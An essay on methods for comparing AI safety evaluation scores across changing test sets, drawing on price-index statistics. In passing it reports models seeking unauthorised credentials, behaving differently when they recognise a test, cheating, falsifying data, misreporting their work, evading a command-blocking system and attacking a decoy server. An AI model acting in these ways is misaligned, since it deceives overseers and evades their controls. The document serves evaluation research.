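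**Changing language.** A set of hateful posts from 2017 lacks the insults that people have started using since. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) give the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. They had 20 language models label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not, and most were worse at recognising hateful posts from the later years. mT0-large's score fell from 0.50 to 0.38. They suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and hate.

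But much of this decline probably comes from a change in the mix of posts. The score, F1, combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of its "hateful" labels that are correct, and it falls when hateful posts become rarer. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, seems to have labelled every post harmless, so we can estimate from its scores on harmless posts that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. If mT0-large had made errors at exactly the same rates in both years, this change alone would have lowered its score to about 0.38. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the change in mix accounts for about four fifths of that drop.

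A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing matched sentences. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined one, keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time, so unfamiliar words do cause errors.

They also checked whether a model's rank on four static hate-speech tests predicted its rank in these two experiments. The correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, and none was clearly different from zero. Ranks on the static tests correlated somewhat better with one another, at 0.36 on average. A high rank on a static test therefore didn't help in picking a model that handled new words well. Some of the correlations were negative, but 20 models are too few to conclude that good static scores predict bad results on changing language.

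A frozen set of test items can't detect a failure that occurs only in tasks invented later. In September, Anthropic searched its models' training runs for episodes in which a model used, or went looking for, passwords and keys it should not have had. In a fixed group of environments that even the oldest models had trained on, the rate was below 0.01% for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had no cases. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training environments, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43%. The fixed group allows a fairer comparison between models, but anyone who relied on it alone would have thought the problem had gone away.

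Outside evaluators can backfill results only if they can still run the old model, and they don't control whether they can. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. During the suspension, an outsider with a new test could not have added either model to the comparison. Open models carry less of this risk because anyone who has saved a copy can run it years later.

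### When models recognise the test

Even with perfectly matched items, two models may not face the same situation if one of them realises it is being tested. That model might behave better than it would in real use, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake.

In the simulated deployment, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the 54,218 tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. To see whether this awareness explained Astra's better results, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had shown it. That removed between 9.6% and 12.4% of the tasks, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. In the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, slightly more than the 53% gap before the tasks were dropped. The gap should have narrowed if Astra had been doing well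 only by spotting tests.

This reanalysis can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without writing that down. This matters more for Astra, which is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows. Dropping tasks because of how a model reacted to them also changes the mix of tasks, since those that look artificial may differ from the rest in other ways. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a judge model saw pairs of real and simulated runs and picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50%, so the simulation was good but not perfect.

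A more direct method is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) added one line to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
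| Original task | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the added line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths, which doubled the apparent improvement between the two models. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Still, a frozen test that both models recognised would have made the drop in cheating from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 look much larger than it is when the same task isn't labelled a test.

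Anthropic has measured how common such awareness is, using tools that examine a model's internal activity as well as its text. According to cheema, in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced something it did. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic does not estimate whether the influence made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore don't know which way to correct the comparison.

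For this reason, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo could not measure this for Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

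## Linking successive test sets through models run on both

Backfilling every old model keeps all comparisons direct, but it is expensive and eventually impossible. A cheaper method is to run only one or two models, called link models, on both the old set and the new one. The evaluator can then use their paired scores to translate results from one set to the other.

Suppose model A was run only on the old test, model C only on the new one, and model B on both. If A failed half as often as B on the old test, and C failed a quarter as often as B on the new test, then C's failure rate is about half of A's. Repeating this step each time the test changes produces a chained series, which links distant rounds through comparisons between neighbouring ones.

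The updated tests in September's GPT-6 Astra card allow comparisons of this kind. In one, coding tasks tempt the model to misreport its work, for example by claiming a check it never ran. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misreported about four times as often as Astra on the original version, and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol on the updated one. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the link, dividing the first multiple by the second puts GPT-6 Sol's rate at slightly more than half of Astra's. In another test, the model needs a search tool that isn't available, and fails if its final answer doesn't admit this. The multiples for that test were ten and nearly sixteen, so GPT-6 Sol's estimated rate is about 63% of Astra's. OpenAI also ran Astra on the updated versions, so it can check both estimates against a direct comparison.

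GPT-5.6 Sol was also run in both rounds of OpenAI's simulated coding work, so it can link them. Astra had 0.47 times as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in the first round, and GPT-6 Sol had 0.64 times as many in the second, which suggests that Astra had about 27% fewer than GPT-6 Sol. The counts are small, at most 73 per model, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 58% fewer to 28% more. OpenAI reports that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of the second set of tasks, so OpenAI must have run Astra on them and could have published the direct comparison.

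### Three ways to convert a score

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the time on the original version of the test with the blocked command (OpenAI calls the blocking system Auto-review) and 7.3% of the time on the updated version. Suppose a later model fails 3% of the time on the updated version. There are three common ways to estimate its failure rate on the original.

- A ratio link multiplies the new score by 5/7.3, which gives 2.1%.
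- A difference link subtracts the 2.3 points by which GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose, which gives 0.7%.
- A log-odds link works with odds, meaning failures divided by passes. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds were 0.0526 on the original version and 0.0787 on the updated one, a ratio of 0.668. The later model's odds are 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309. Multiplying by 0.668 gives 0.0207, or a failure rate of 2.0%. (On a logarithmic scale this is the same as subtracting a constant, hence the name.)

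Rates were higher on the decoy-server test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attacking the decoy went from 55.4% to 59.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, attacked it 19.7% of the time on the updated version.

| Link | Auto-review: 3% on the updated version | Decoy server: 19.7% on the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 2.1% | 18.3% |
| Difference | 0.7% | 15.5% |
| Log-odds | 2.0% | 17.1% |

The right link depends on how the update changed the test. A ratio link is exact if the update multiplied every model's failure rate by the same factor. Removing items that every model passes does this, as in OpenAI's filtered jailbreak test. Switching to a grader that catches more of the real failures also does this, as long as it catches the same fraction for every model.

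Ratio links work badly at high failure rates. If a model had attacked the decoy 95% of the time on the original version, the ratio link would predict 102% on the updated one. Ratio links also give different results depending on whether the evaluator uses pass rates or failure rates. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95% and then 92.7% of the Auto-review runs, so a link based on pass rates converts a later pass rate of 97% to 99.4%, which is a failure rate of 0.6%. A link based on failure rates gives a failure rate of 2.1%.

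A difference link is right when the update added the same number of failures for every model. This would happen if, in a 1,000-item test, the evaluator replaced 23 items that every model passed with 23 faulty ones that the grader always marks as failures. Otherwise, a difference link is risky at low failure rates. For example, a later score of 2% on the updated Auto-review test would convert to −0.3%, which is impossible.

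A log-odds link suits a test that has become harder throughout. Its estimates always stay between 0% and 100%, and they are the same whether it is applied to pass rates or failure rates. At low failure rates it nearly matches the ratio link, so for Auto-review an evaluator can report "about 2%" without choosing between the two. Reporting 0.7% instead would require evidence that the update added failures unrelated to how the models behave.

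OpenAI describes its updates only as slight, but it splits the Auto-review failures by type. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in the blocking system in 0.3% of runs on both versions. Nearly all its other failures were attempts to retry a similar command, so retries must account for almost all of the rise. The ratio link would convert a 0.3% rate of exploiting gaps into 0.2%, even though the update doesn't seem to have affected that behaviour, so the link for one kind of failure may be wrong for another.

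The link model's two scores also have to come from the same settings. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 48% on what appears to be the decoy test, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Someone who took the old score from the announcement and the new one from the card would calculate that the update raised the rate by 24%, but using the card for both scores gives 8%.

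### Which models can serve as links

As models improve, the newest one will often be the worst choice of link. GPT-6 Astra can't link either of these tests, because it scored zero on both versions of each. A ratio link would divide zero by zero, and a log-odds link would need the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. A difference link would be zero, implying that the updates changed nothing, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rates rose by 2.3 and 4.2 points.

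A test OpenAI used to measure how models react to warnings from their environment, such as an "access denied" message, is better suited to linking. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs on the original version, and Astra did in 19%. OpenAI then scored both models on an updated version.

Two link models are better than one because all three conversions fit a single model's scores perfectly, so the evaluator can't tell which is right. Suppose an update to the test set raises every model's odds of failing by a fifth. A model at 64% would go to 68.1%, and one at 19% would go to 22.0%. If the evaluator had only the first model's scores, a ratio link would predict 20.2% for the second model and a difference link 23.1%. The second model's actual score therefore helps identify the right conversion, although telling 20.2% from 22.0% with any confidence would take about 2,000 runs.

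Using more link models also shows how much the conversion depends on the choice of model. Suppose three models' failure rates rise from 5% to 7.3%, from 10% to 12%, and from 20% to 26% between the old test set and the new one. The ratios are 1.46, 1.20 and 1.30, with a geometric mean of 1.32. A later score of 3% on the new set converts to 2.3% on the old set using the mean, and to anything from 2.1% to 2.5% using one model alone. No number of link models is always enough, but I would treat three with clearly different failure rates as a sensible minimum where the evaluator can run that many.

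The link also has sampling error. If both of GPT-5.6 Sol's Auto-review scores came from 1,000 runs, that error alone means the 2.1% could be anywhere between 1.4% and 2.9%.

The link model must also fail on the same kinds of items as the models it connects. In the two-category example, a ratio link through the old model converts the new model's 8.0% to 4.1%, as indirect standardization does. The actual figure is 3.8%, so the link works well.

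A different model might fail 5% of ordinary requests and 11% of agent tasks. It would also score 8.0% on the new set, so the link would again give an old-set score of 4.1%, but the model would fail 6.2% of the old set. The extra agent tasks raise its score much less than the link model's because it fails them only about twice as often as ordinary requests, compared with ten times as often for the link model.

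Two models with the same overall score can therefore need different conversions. An evaluator with category rates can avoid much of this problem by linking each category separately and then combining the results under a standard mix. It is also best to avoid a link model whose failures the testers used to pick the new items.

### Making the link in time

The evaluator has to score the link models on the old test before it disappears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card published on 7 October, still lists the Auto-review and warnings tests under "Obeying Restrictions" but no longer lists the decoy test there. It also adds a test called Blocker Deception, which appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November. A new test has no earlier version to link to, so it has to start its own series.

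The choice of comparison model also matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. On any test where GPT-6 Astra scored zero, "similar to Astra" can't be converted into a score on an older version of the test. To continue the series, an evaluator would have to run GPT-5.6 Sol, or another model that still fails sometimes, alongside the new models.

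### Chain drift

A chained series can end at a different value from where it started even when every failure rate returns to its starting value. Price statisticians call this chain drift. Suppose a developer releases three models in turn and tests them on coding tasks and office tasks.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on coding tasks | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Failure rate on office tasks | 10% | 20% | 10% |
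| Mix in that model's test set (coding/office) | 50/50 | 20/80 | 50/50 or 20/80 |

Model C behaves exactly like model A. The mix changed because testers noticed that B was failing at office work and added more office tasks.

If the developer tests each new model on its predecessor's set, the series is a chained Laspeyres index. On A's set, B fails 12.5% and A fails 10%, a ratio of 1.25. On B's set, C fails 10% and B fails 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%, a ratio of 0.588. The product of the two ratios is 0.735, so a reader would conclude that C fails 26% less often than A, although the two models do not differ.

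The error arises because office tasks made up half of the test when office failures doubled, but 80% when those failures then halved. The improvement therefore counted for more than the deterioration. If the mix returned to 50/50 and the same cycle happened twice more, the series would fall to 0.40, even though the last model would be no better than the first.

A Fisher index, which combines the old and new weights at each step, does better but isn't immune.

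| Chained index | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.25 | 0.588 | 0.735 |
| Fisher, if the mix returns to 50/50 | 1.458 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| Fisher, if the mix stays at 20/80 | 1.458 | 0.588 | 0.857 |

The Fisher series returns to 1 only if the mix also returns to what it was at the start. Testers rarely remove items they have just added, so the last row is more realistic.

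If both ratios used the same weights, there would be no drift. B's weighted failure rate would be the numerator of the first ratio and the denominator of the second, so multiplying the ratios would cancel it and leave a direct comparison of C with A.

This kind of drift makes models look safer than they are, because testers add items where a model has just got worse. By contrast, substitution tends to push a chained Laspeyres index of consumer prices upwards.

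Two checks can reveal the problem. The circularity test compares the chained result with a direct comparison of the first and last models on the same set. Here, any set would show that A and C are equal. The unity test repeats the first round at the end of the series, with its original rates and mix, and checks whether the chain returns to 1.

### How large drift gets in price data

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics updates the weights in its chained consumer price index every month. Its economists tested a close copy of the index on data from December 1999 to December 2017. The copy uses the Törnqvist formula, a geometric average of price changes weighted by the average spending shares of the two months. Over the 18 years the copy rose 39.9%, and drift added about 0.11% a year, or 2.1% in total.

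The circularity test result depended heavily on the months compared. Measured from December 1999, the drift was 4.6% by December 2013 but only 1.0% by January 2014, because spending in December resembles other Decembers more than it resembles January. Drift shrank when the economists updated the weights less often. A monthly chained Laspeyres index drifted upwards a lot, and some individual categories drifted substantially even with the better formula.

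Drift was much worse in data on individual products. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) examines household purchases of food, drink, toiletries and similar goods from 2012 to 2019, covering more than 290,000 products and 300 million transactions. A monthly chained Törnqvist index fell by 16% over the period, while an index designed to avoid drift rose by 2.5%. In ten of the 178 product categories, the chained index fell by more than 50%, which the researchers consider implausible.

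Stockpiling is one reason the index falls a little further with every sale. When detergent goes on sale, people buy a lot of it, so the price cut gets a large weight. When the price goes back up, they still have detergent at home and buy little, so the rise gets a small weight.

But a fixed basket wasn't a good alternative for these goods. By the final month, only 32% of spending was on products that people had also bought in the first month, so a direct comparison would have left out about two thirds of the spending.

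Fox and colleagues also tried linking each month to the most similar earlier month instead of the one just before it, but this reduced the bias only marginally. Their results give little reason to expect that linking each AI test set to the older set it most resembles would solve the problem.

The gap between 2.1% and roughly 18 points suggests that drift depends on what is being chained. The Bureau's index combines broad categories of goods, whose prices and shares change fairly smoothly. The supermarket's combines single products, which come and go and whose sales fluctuate sharply. Categories of test items are more like the Bureau's categories, and individual prompts are more like the supermarket's products, so an evaluator should expect less drift from chaining category rates than from chaining the prompts that two neighbouring sets share.

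### Multilateral indexes

A chain uses only one route from the first round to the last. Multilateral indexes use information from all the rounds at once. The best-known method is GEKS, named after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc. To compare round a with round b, it takes every round c in turn, goes from a to c and from c to b, and averages the results geometrically. With T rounds and a Fisher index F for each pair,

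GEKS(a, b) = [F(a,1)F(1,b) × F(a,2)F(2,b) × … × F(a,T)F(T,b)]^(1/T)

When c is a or b itself, the route is just the direct comparison, so that comparison counts twice.

In the example where the mix stays at 20/80, comparing A with C directly gives 1, and comparing them through B gives 0.857. GEKS gives (1 × 0.857 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.950, which reduces the false improvement from 14% to 5%.

Fox and colleagues describe multilateral indexes as free from chain drift by construction, meaning that multiplying the GEKS results for A to B and B to C gives exactly the GEKS result for A to C. The index can still differ from 1 when the failure rates return to their original values, as in the 0.950 result. An evaluator who only wants to compare two models, and can run both on one set, will do better with the direct comparison. GEKS is more useful for a table of many models whose pairwise comparisons should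 all be consistent.

The main drawback is that adding a new model changes old results. Before model C is added, the comparison of A with B gives a ratio of 1.458, meaning that B fails 46% more often. Adding C raises the ratio to 1.534, or 53% more often, although nobody has retested A or B. Statistical agencies generally don't revise their headline consumer price indexes, because governments and employers use them to set benefits and wages.

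The agencies solve this by calculating the multilateral index over a moving window and splicing each new window onto the published series. Splicing brings back some drift, though much less than an ordinary chain produces. Fox and colleagues got good results from a version of GEKS based on the Törnqvist formula, with a 25-month window and a splice that averages over the months where the windows overlap. Drift was worst in categories where many products entered and left the market, and longer windows helped most there.

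AI developers have less reason to avoid revisions. OpenAI already corrects published cards, as it did in September after finding that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's health scores. A dated table, with every model's position recalculated after each release, would work as long as readers could still find earlier editions.

The Törnqvist version, however, would be a poor choice for failure rates. It multiplies ratios, so a single category where the new model never fails can make the whole index zero. Without the confirmation policy, Astra scored 0.0% in four of the seven categories in OpenAI's workplace test. A Fisher index adds up the failures before dividing, so problems arise only when a model's total is zero.

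GEKS also requires a comparison between every pair of rounds. If all the sets share the same categories, the evaluator can calculate these comparisons from existing category rates. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run every model on every set. For five rounds, that takes 25 runs, compared with 13 for a chained Fisher index, which requires running each model only on its own set and the neighbouring ones. An evaluator who can do all 25 runs can compare the models directly on every set and may not need an index.

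### Fixed or chained?

The case for a fixed set is that its comparison of the first and last models doesn't depend on what happened in between. If those models behave the same way, the set will show no difference apart from chance, and no sequence of updates can add up to a false trend. Readers can also understand the comparison without knowing index formulas.

Supporters of chaining reply that an exact comparison can still be about the wrong things. The 2004 international manual on consumer price indexes, quoted by Fox and colleagues, favors chained indexes where products turn over quickly, because fixed ones soon stop representing the market. The economist Alfred Marshall proposed chaining in the nineteenth century partly so that new goods could enter an index. An evaluator who has to add computer-use tests to a set built for chatbots faces much the same problem.

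Kurtzon distinguishes "good" drift from "bad" drift in a chained index. Good drift is the part of the gap between a chained and a fixed series that arises because people now buy different things, which a chained index is meant to capture. Bad drift is the movement that remains even when prices and quantities have both returned to their starting point.

Chaining works best when rates and weights change smoothly in one direction, and worst when they fluctuate. Alignment metrics can fluctuate a good deal. Scores on a bias test rose and then fell back across three successive Qwen models, which is close to the pattern in the example. When testers add items after each bad result, they also shift the weights toward the kinds of items the model just failed, which is how the false improvement in the example arose.

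I think the best compromise is to chain only when the test has to change and, about once a year, to run the oldest working model on the newest set. If the direct and chained results differ by more than chance can explain, the direct result should take precedence for the kinds of task that both models were built to handle. For newer kinds of task, the chain may be the only comparison available.

Chaining also cancels out any rise in failures that comes with a new kind of task, and no formula can prevent this. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.3% on the updated Auto-review test counts the same as its 5% on the original. This is correct if the items only became harder. But if the new items represent a danger that users now face, the chained series will stay flat while failures in real use increase. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about GPT-6.2. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground,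 because the challenge is growing and the tests are becoming more misleading. Publishing the crude rate on each new set next to the chained series would at least let readers see the jump that the link removed.

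## Reweighting results when the old model cannot be rerun

Backfilling and linking both need a model that still runs. If the developer has withdrawn the old model and nobody scored a link model on both sets, only the stored results remain, which list each item with the model's response and a pass or fail. It is then best to freeze the test and run the new model on the old items. But those items may have leaked, the software may no longer work, or the evaluator may want to know about the new mix of items. In those cases, the evaluator can reweight either model's results, which means counting some items more than others so that the results represent a different mix.

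Category-level standardization does the same reweighting with category rates, but item-level records let the evaluator sort the items again. In the routine-and-risky version of the two-category example, reweighting the old model's results to a 50/50 mix gives a failure rate of 11.0%, but a rerun would have given 6.5%. An evaluator who still has the items can label each agent task as routine or risky and weight three categories instead of two: 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 6.5%.

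### Three ways to set the weights

Let wᵢ be the weight of item i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the model failed it and 0 if it passed. The reweighted failure rate is

R = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

or the share of the total weight that falls on failed items.

**Post-stratification** gives every item in category k the weight qₖ/sₖ, where qₖ is the category's share of the target mix and sₖ is its share of the stored items. It requires each item's category and each category's target share.

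| Stored results | Target mix | Weight of an ordinary request | Weight of an agent task | Reweighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 1,000 items, 50/50 | 80/20 | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | 3.8% |
| Old model, 1,000 items, 80/20 | 50/50 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 11.0% |

The categories can be levels of difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different styles, but some rewrites failed, so the surviving set could contain too many easy questions. To correct for this, the paper grouped the original prompts by all the tested models' average performance and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. Averaging keeps a question from looking hard just because one model did badly on it.

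**Raking** suits an evaluator who knows several totals but not how they combine. Suppose one report says that half of current use is agent tasks and another says that 40% of it is in languages other than English. The evaluator starts with every weight at 1 and adjusts for one feature at a time:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × (target share of i's group) / (current weighted share of i's group)

Reweighting to match the languages changes the category shares, so the evaluator repeats the cycle until both match their targets. In this example, the first cycle ends with agent tasks back down from 50% to 44%. Raking requires every item's value on each feature and a separate target total for each feature.

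| Old model's items | Number | Failures | Final weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, English | 600 | 9 | 0.39 | 23.6% |
| Ordinary, other languages | 200 | 7 | 1.32 | 26.4% |
| Agent, English | 180 | 33 | 2.02 | 36.4% |
| Agent, other languages | 20 | 7 | 6.79 | 13.6% |

The raked failure rate is 12.7%. Raking fills in the missing combination by assuming that category and language are associated as they were in the stored items. The same two totals would give a rate of 10.7% if all the use in other languages were ordinary requests, and 16.6% if it were all agent tasks.

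**Probability-ratio weights** divide an item's probability under the target mix by its probability under the sampling that actually took place:

wᵢ = p_target(i) / p_sample(i)

Suppose an evaluator tested one in ten of the conversations that a safety filter had flagged and one in a thousand of the rest. To estimate the failure rate over all traffic, the evaluator counts each flagged conversation as 10 and each of the others as 1,000. Hait (2026) stresses in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that the target mix defines what the evaluator is estimating, while the sampling plan only determines where the data come from, so the two need not match. But the evaluator must have recorded the selection probabilities. If someone simply picked interesting cases, those probabilities are unknown, and the evaluator can't weight the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

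All three methods assume that, among items with the same recorded features, results follow the same pattern in the target as in the stored sample. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds this into its formula for deployment-weighted scores. The 11.0% above was wrong because "agent task" was too coarse a feature for this assumption to hold.

### Effective sample size

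Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavy items can dominate it. The usual measure of this loss, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the new model, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 500 × 1.6² + 500 × 0.4² = 1,360, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,360, or about 735. For the old model, the squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640. In the raking example, the effective sample size is only about 476, mainly because 20 items have nearly 14% of the weight.

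These figures approximate how many items drawn directly from the target mix would give the same precision. The approximation treats every item as equally noisy, whatever its weight. Failure rates break that rule: a category with a 15% failure rate has about 13 times the variance of one with a 1% rate. When the categories are known, it is better to add up their variances, using the formula Hait gives for a stratified estimate. For failure rates it becomes

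variance of R = Σ qₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ

where nₖ is the number of stored items in category k.

| | Effective sample size | Standard error it implies | Standard error by category | Sample size that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, moved to 80/20 | 735 | 0.71 points | 0.48 points | about 1,600 |
| Old model, moved to 50/50 | 640 | 1.24 points | 1.44 points | about 475 |

Kish's figure is too pessimistic in the first row and too optimistic in the second. The new model's test had more agent tasks than the 80/20 target, and because agent tasks are the noisy category, the extra ones made the reweighted result more precise. The best split for that target would have been about 53/47, close to the 50/50 actually used. The old model's test had only 200 agent tasks, and reweighting makes them count for half of the result.

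It therefore matters which model's results are adjusted. On the old mix, the new model is better by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.84. On the new mix, it is better by 3.0 points, but with a standard error of 1.66. If either mix would answer the question, adjusting the new model's results to the old mix gives the clearer comparison here.

Kish's formula remains useful when almost every item has its own weight, or when a category has too few items to estimate its variance. For example, a category with ten items and no failures would contribute a variance of zero, which is too low. Hait recommends using effective sample size as a diagnostic for data already collected, and improving allocation in future tests.

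### Kinds of item the old model never faced

Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of item that is missing from the stored results. Its share of the sample is zero, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The stored sample must therefore contain every kind of item in the target mix.

The new test is 50% ordinary requests, 40% agent tasks and 10% computer use, which the old model never attempted. The old model failed 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of agent tasks, so these two categories contribute 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.0 points to its overall failure rate. Computer use could add anything from 0 points, if the old model would never have failed, to 10 points, if it would always have failed. Its overall failure rate is therefore between 9.0% and 19.0%, and more data on the other categories would not narrow that ten-point range.

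Even so, the bounds can show which model did better. The new model failed 8.0% of this test, so it did better by 1 to 11 points, however the old model would have done on computer use. With 1,000 items per model, though, a 1-point lead could be chance. Reweighting the new model's results to the old mix avoids the need for the missing results, because computer use then gets a weight of zero, but the comparison covers only what the old test covered.

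Price statisticians have the same problem when a new good has no price in the earlier period. They usually impute one, and most of their methods also apply here.

| Treatment of the new good | Counterpart for computer use | Assumption | Old model's implied rate on computer use | Old model's overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out until it has two prices | Compare the models on the other 90% | Failures changed in the same proportion as in the rest of the test | 40.9% | 13.1% |
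| Apply the price change of similar goods | Apply the change on agent tasks | Failures changed in the same proportion as on agent tasks | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| Borrow the earlier price of a close substitute | Borrow the old model's rate on agent tasks | Computer use was no harder for the old model than other agent tasks | 20.0% | 11.0% |

The third assumption looks doubtful, because the new model failed computer use tasks twice as often as other agent tasks (25% against 12.5%). Another method, hedonic imputation, predicts a missing price from the good's features, such as a laptop's memory and screen size. An evaluator could similarly predict the old model's failures from a task's number of steps or the tools it involves, assuming these features matter in the same way for tasks the old model never attempted.

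For a good that didn't exist yet, economists also use a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. They have to estimate this price from demand because prices have no upper limit. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so evaluators can publish the full range of possible values next to any imputed figure.

### Items written afresh each round

Some evaluators have a language model write new items for every round, which makes leaks less of a problem but leaves the rounds with no items in common. If the generator, its instructions and its quotas stay the same, the items in two rounds are samples from one population and differ only by chance and in category shares. If the generator changes, reweighting can correct only for recorded features. *BenchBench* (2026), which compares automatic benchmark writers, publishes suitable records. It tags every item by format, intended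 difficulty, language and whether it is adversarial, and includes a report on each set's quotas.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested whether new items can substitute for a static set. It compared 24 models on refusing harmful requests, avoiding false statements, answering harmless requests that sound risky, and protecting personal data. For the first three, a language model wrote candidate items from outside sources such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents. Automatic checks removed invalid items, and three small models attempted the rest. Their results guided the next batch. After eight batches, a selection program favoured items that were hard, divided the models, and differed from one another and from the static items. For safety, it kept 1,768 of 4,656 candidates.

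The researchers ran the whole process three times and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. (They report stability as (1 + τ)/2, so their 0.966 for safety corresponds to a τ of 0.93.)

| | Agreement between generated sets (τ) | Agreement with the static leaderboard (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.93 | −0.02 |
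| Avoiding false statements | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The generated sets agreed well with one another, but on safety their ranking of models was unrelated to the static ranking. The static safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two scan its output for harmful language. Models that refuse a lot did well on the new items but poorly on the output scans. When the static score included only the seven refusal tests, its agreement with the generated sets rose to 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.84). So new items can replace old ones fairly well for ranking models, provided both sets measure the same kind of failure.

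A stable ranking of models is not enough for a comparison over time. If a generator writes harder items each year and every model's failure rate rises by 10 points, the ranking stays the same, but a new model's score is no longer comparable with an old model's stored one. Encouragingly, when Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small models with much stronger ones and regenerated the safety items, the average difference in a tested model's refusal rate was 0.1 points. However, rises and falls may have cancelled out in that average. The published rates also need care, because Gemma-3-27B has a safe rate of 85.5% in the main ranking and 13.5% in a comparison of graders, apparently for the same grader and test.

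The selection step also makes reweighting difficult. Each run uses the record of earlier runs to favour items unlike existing ones, so the population of items changes by design, and no item has a known probability of selection.

The privacy items are easier to adjust because they come from six fixed templates. GPT-5 mini leaked personal data in 93.4% of requests to paraphrase a document and in none of the requests framed as database queries. Its overall leak rate was about 47% with the six templates equally common. Dropping the paraphrase template would lower that rate to 38%, but an evaluator who had recorded each item's template could trace the drop to the missing template and compare the two rounds on the other five.

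### Weights estimated from the text

Without tags or selection probabilities, an evaluator can try to estimate weights from the wording of the items. One way is to train a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that item x came from the new set, and ρ is the share of new items in its training data, the weight of an old item is

w(x) = [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × [c(x)/(1 − c(x))]

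With equal numbers of old and new items, an old item that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula to carry corrections to AI graders' confidence scores from one kind of task to another. In a simulation with known true weights, the estimated weights reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as the true weights did (0.257). On real tasks, the error was 0.362 with or without weights. The classifier typically separated the two sets of questions perfectly, so there was no overlap to exploit. Yet after the researchers capped and rescaled the weights, the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The old items all ended up with nearly the same weight, presumably because they were about equally unlike the new ones. An evaluator who looked only at the effective sample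 size would have thought the two sets were almost identical.

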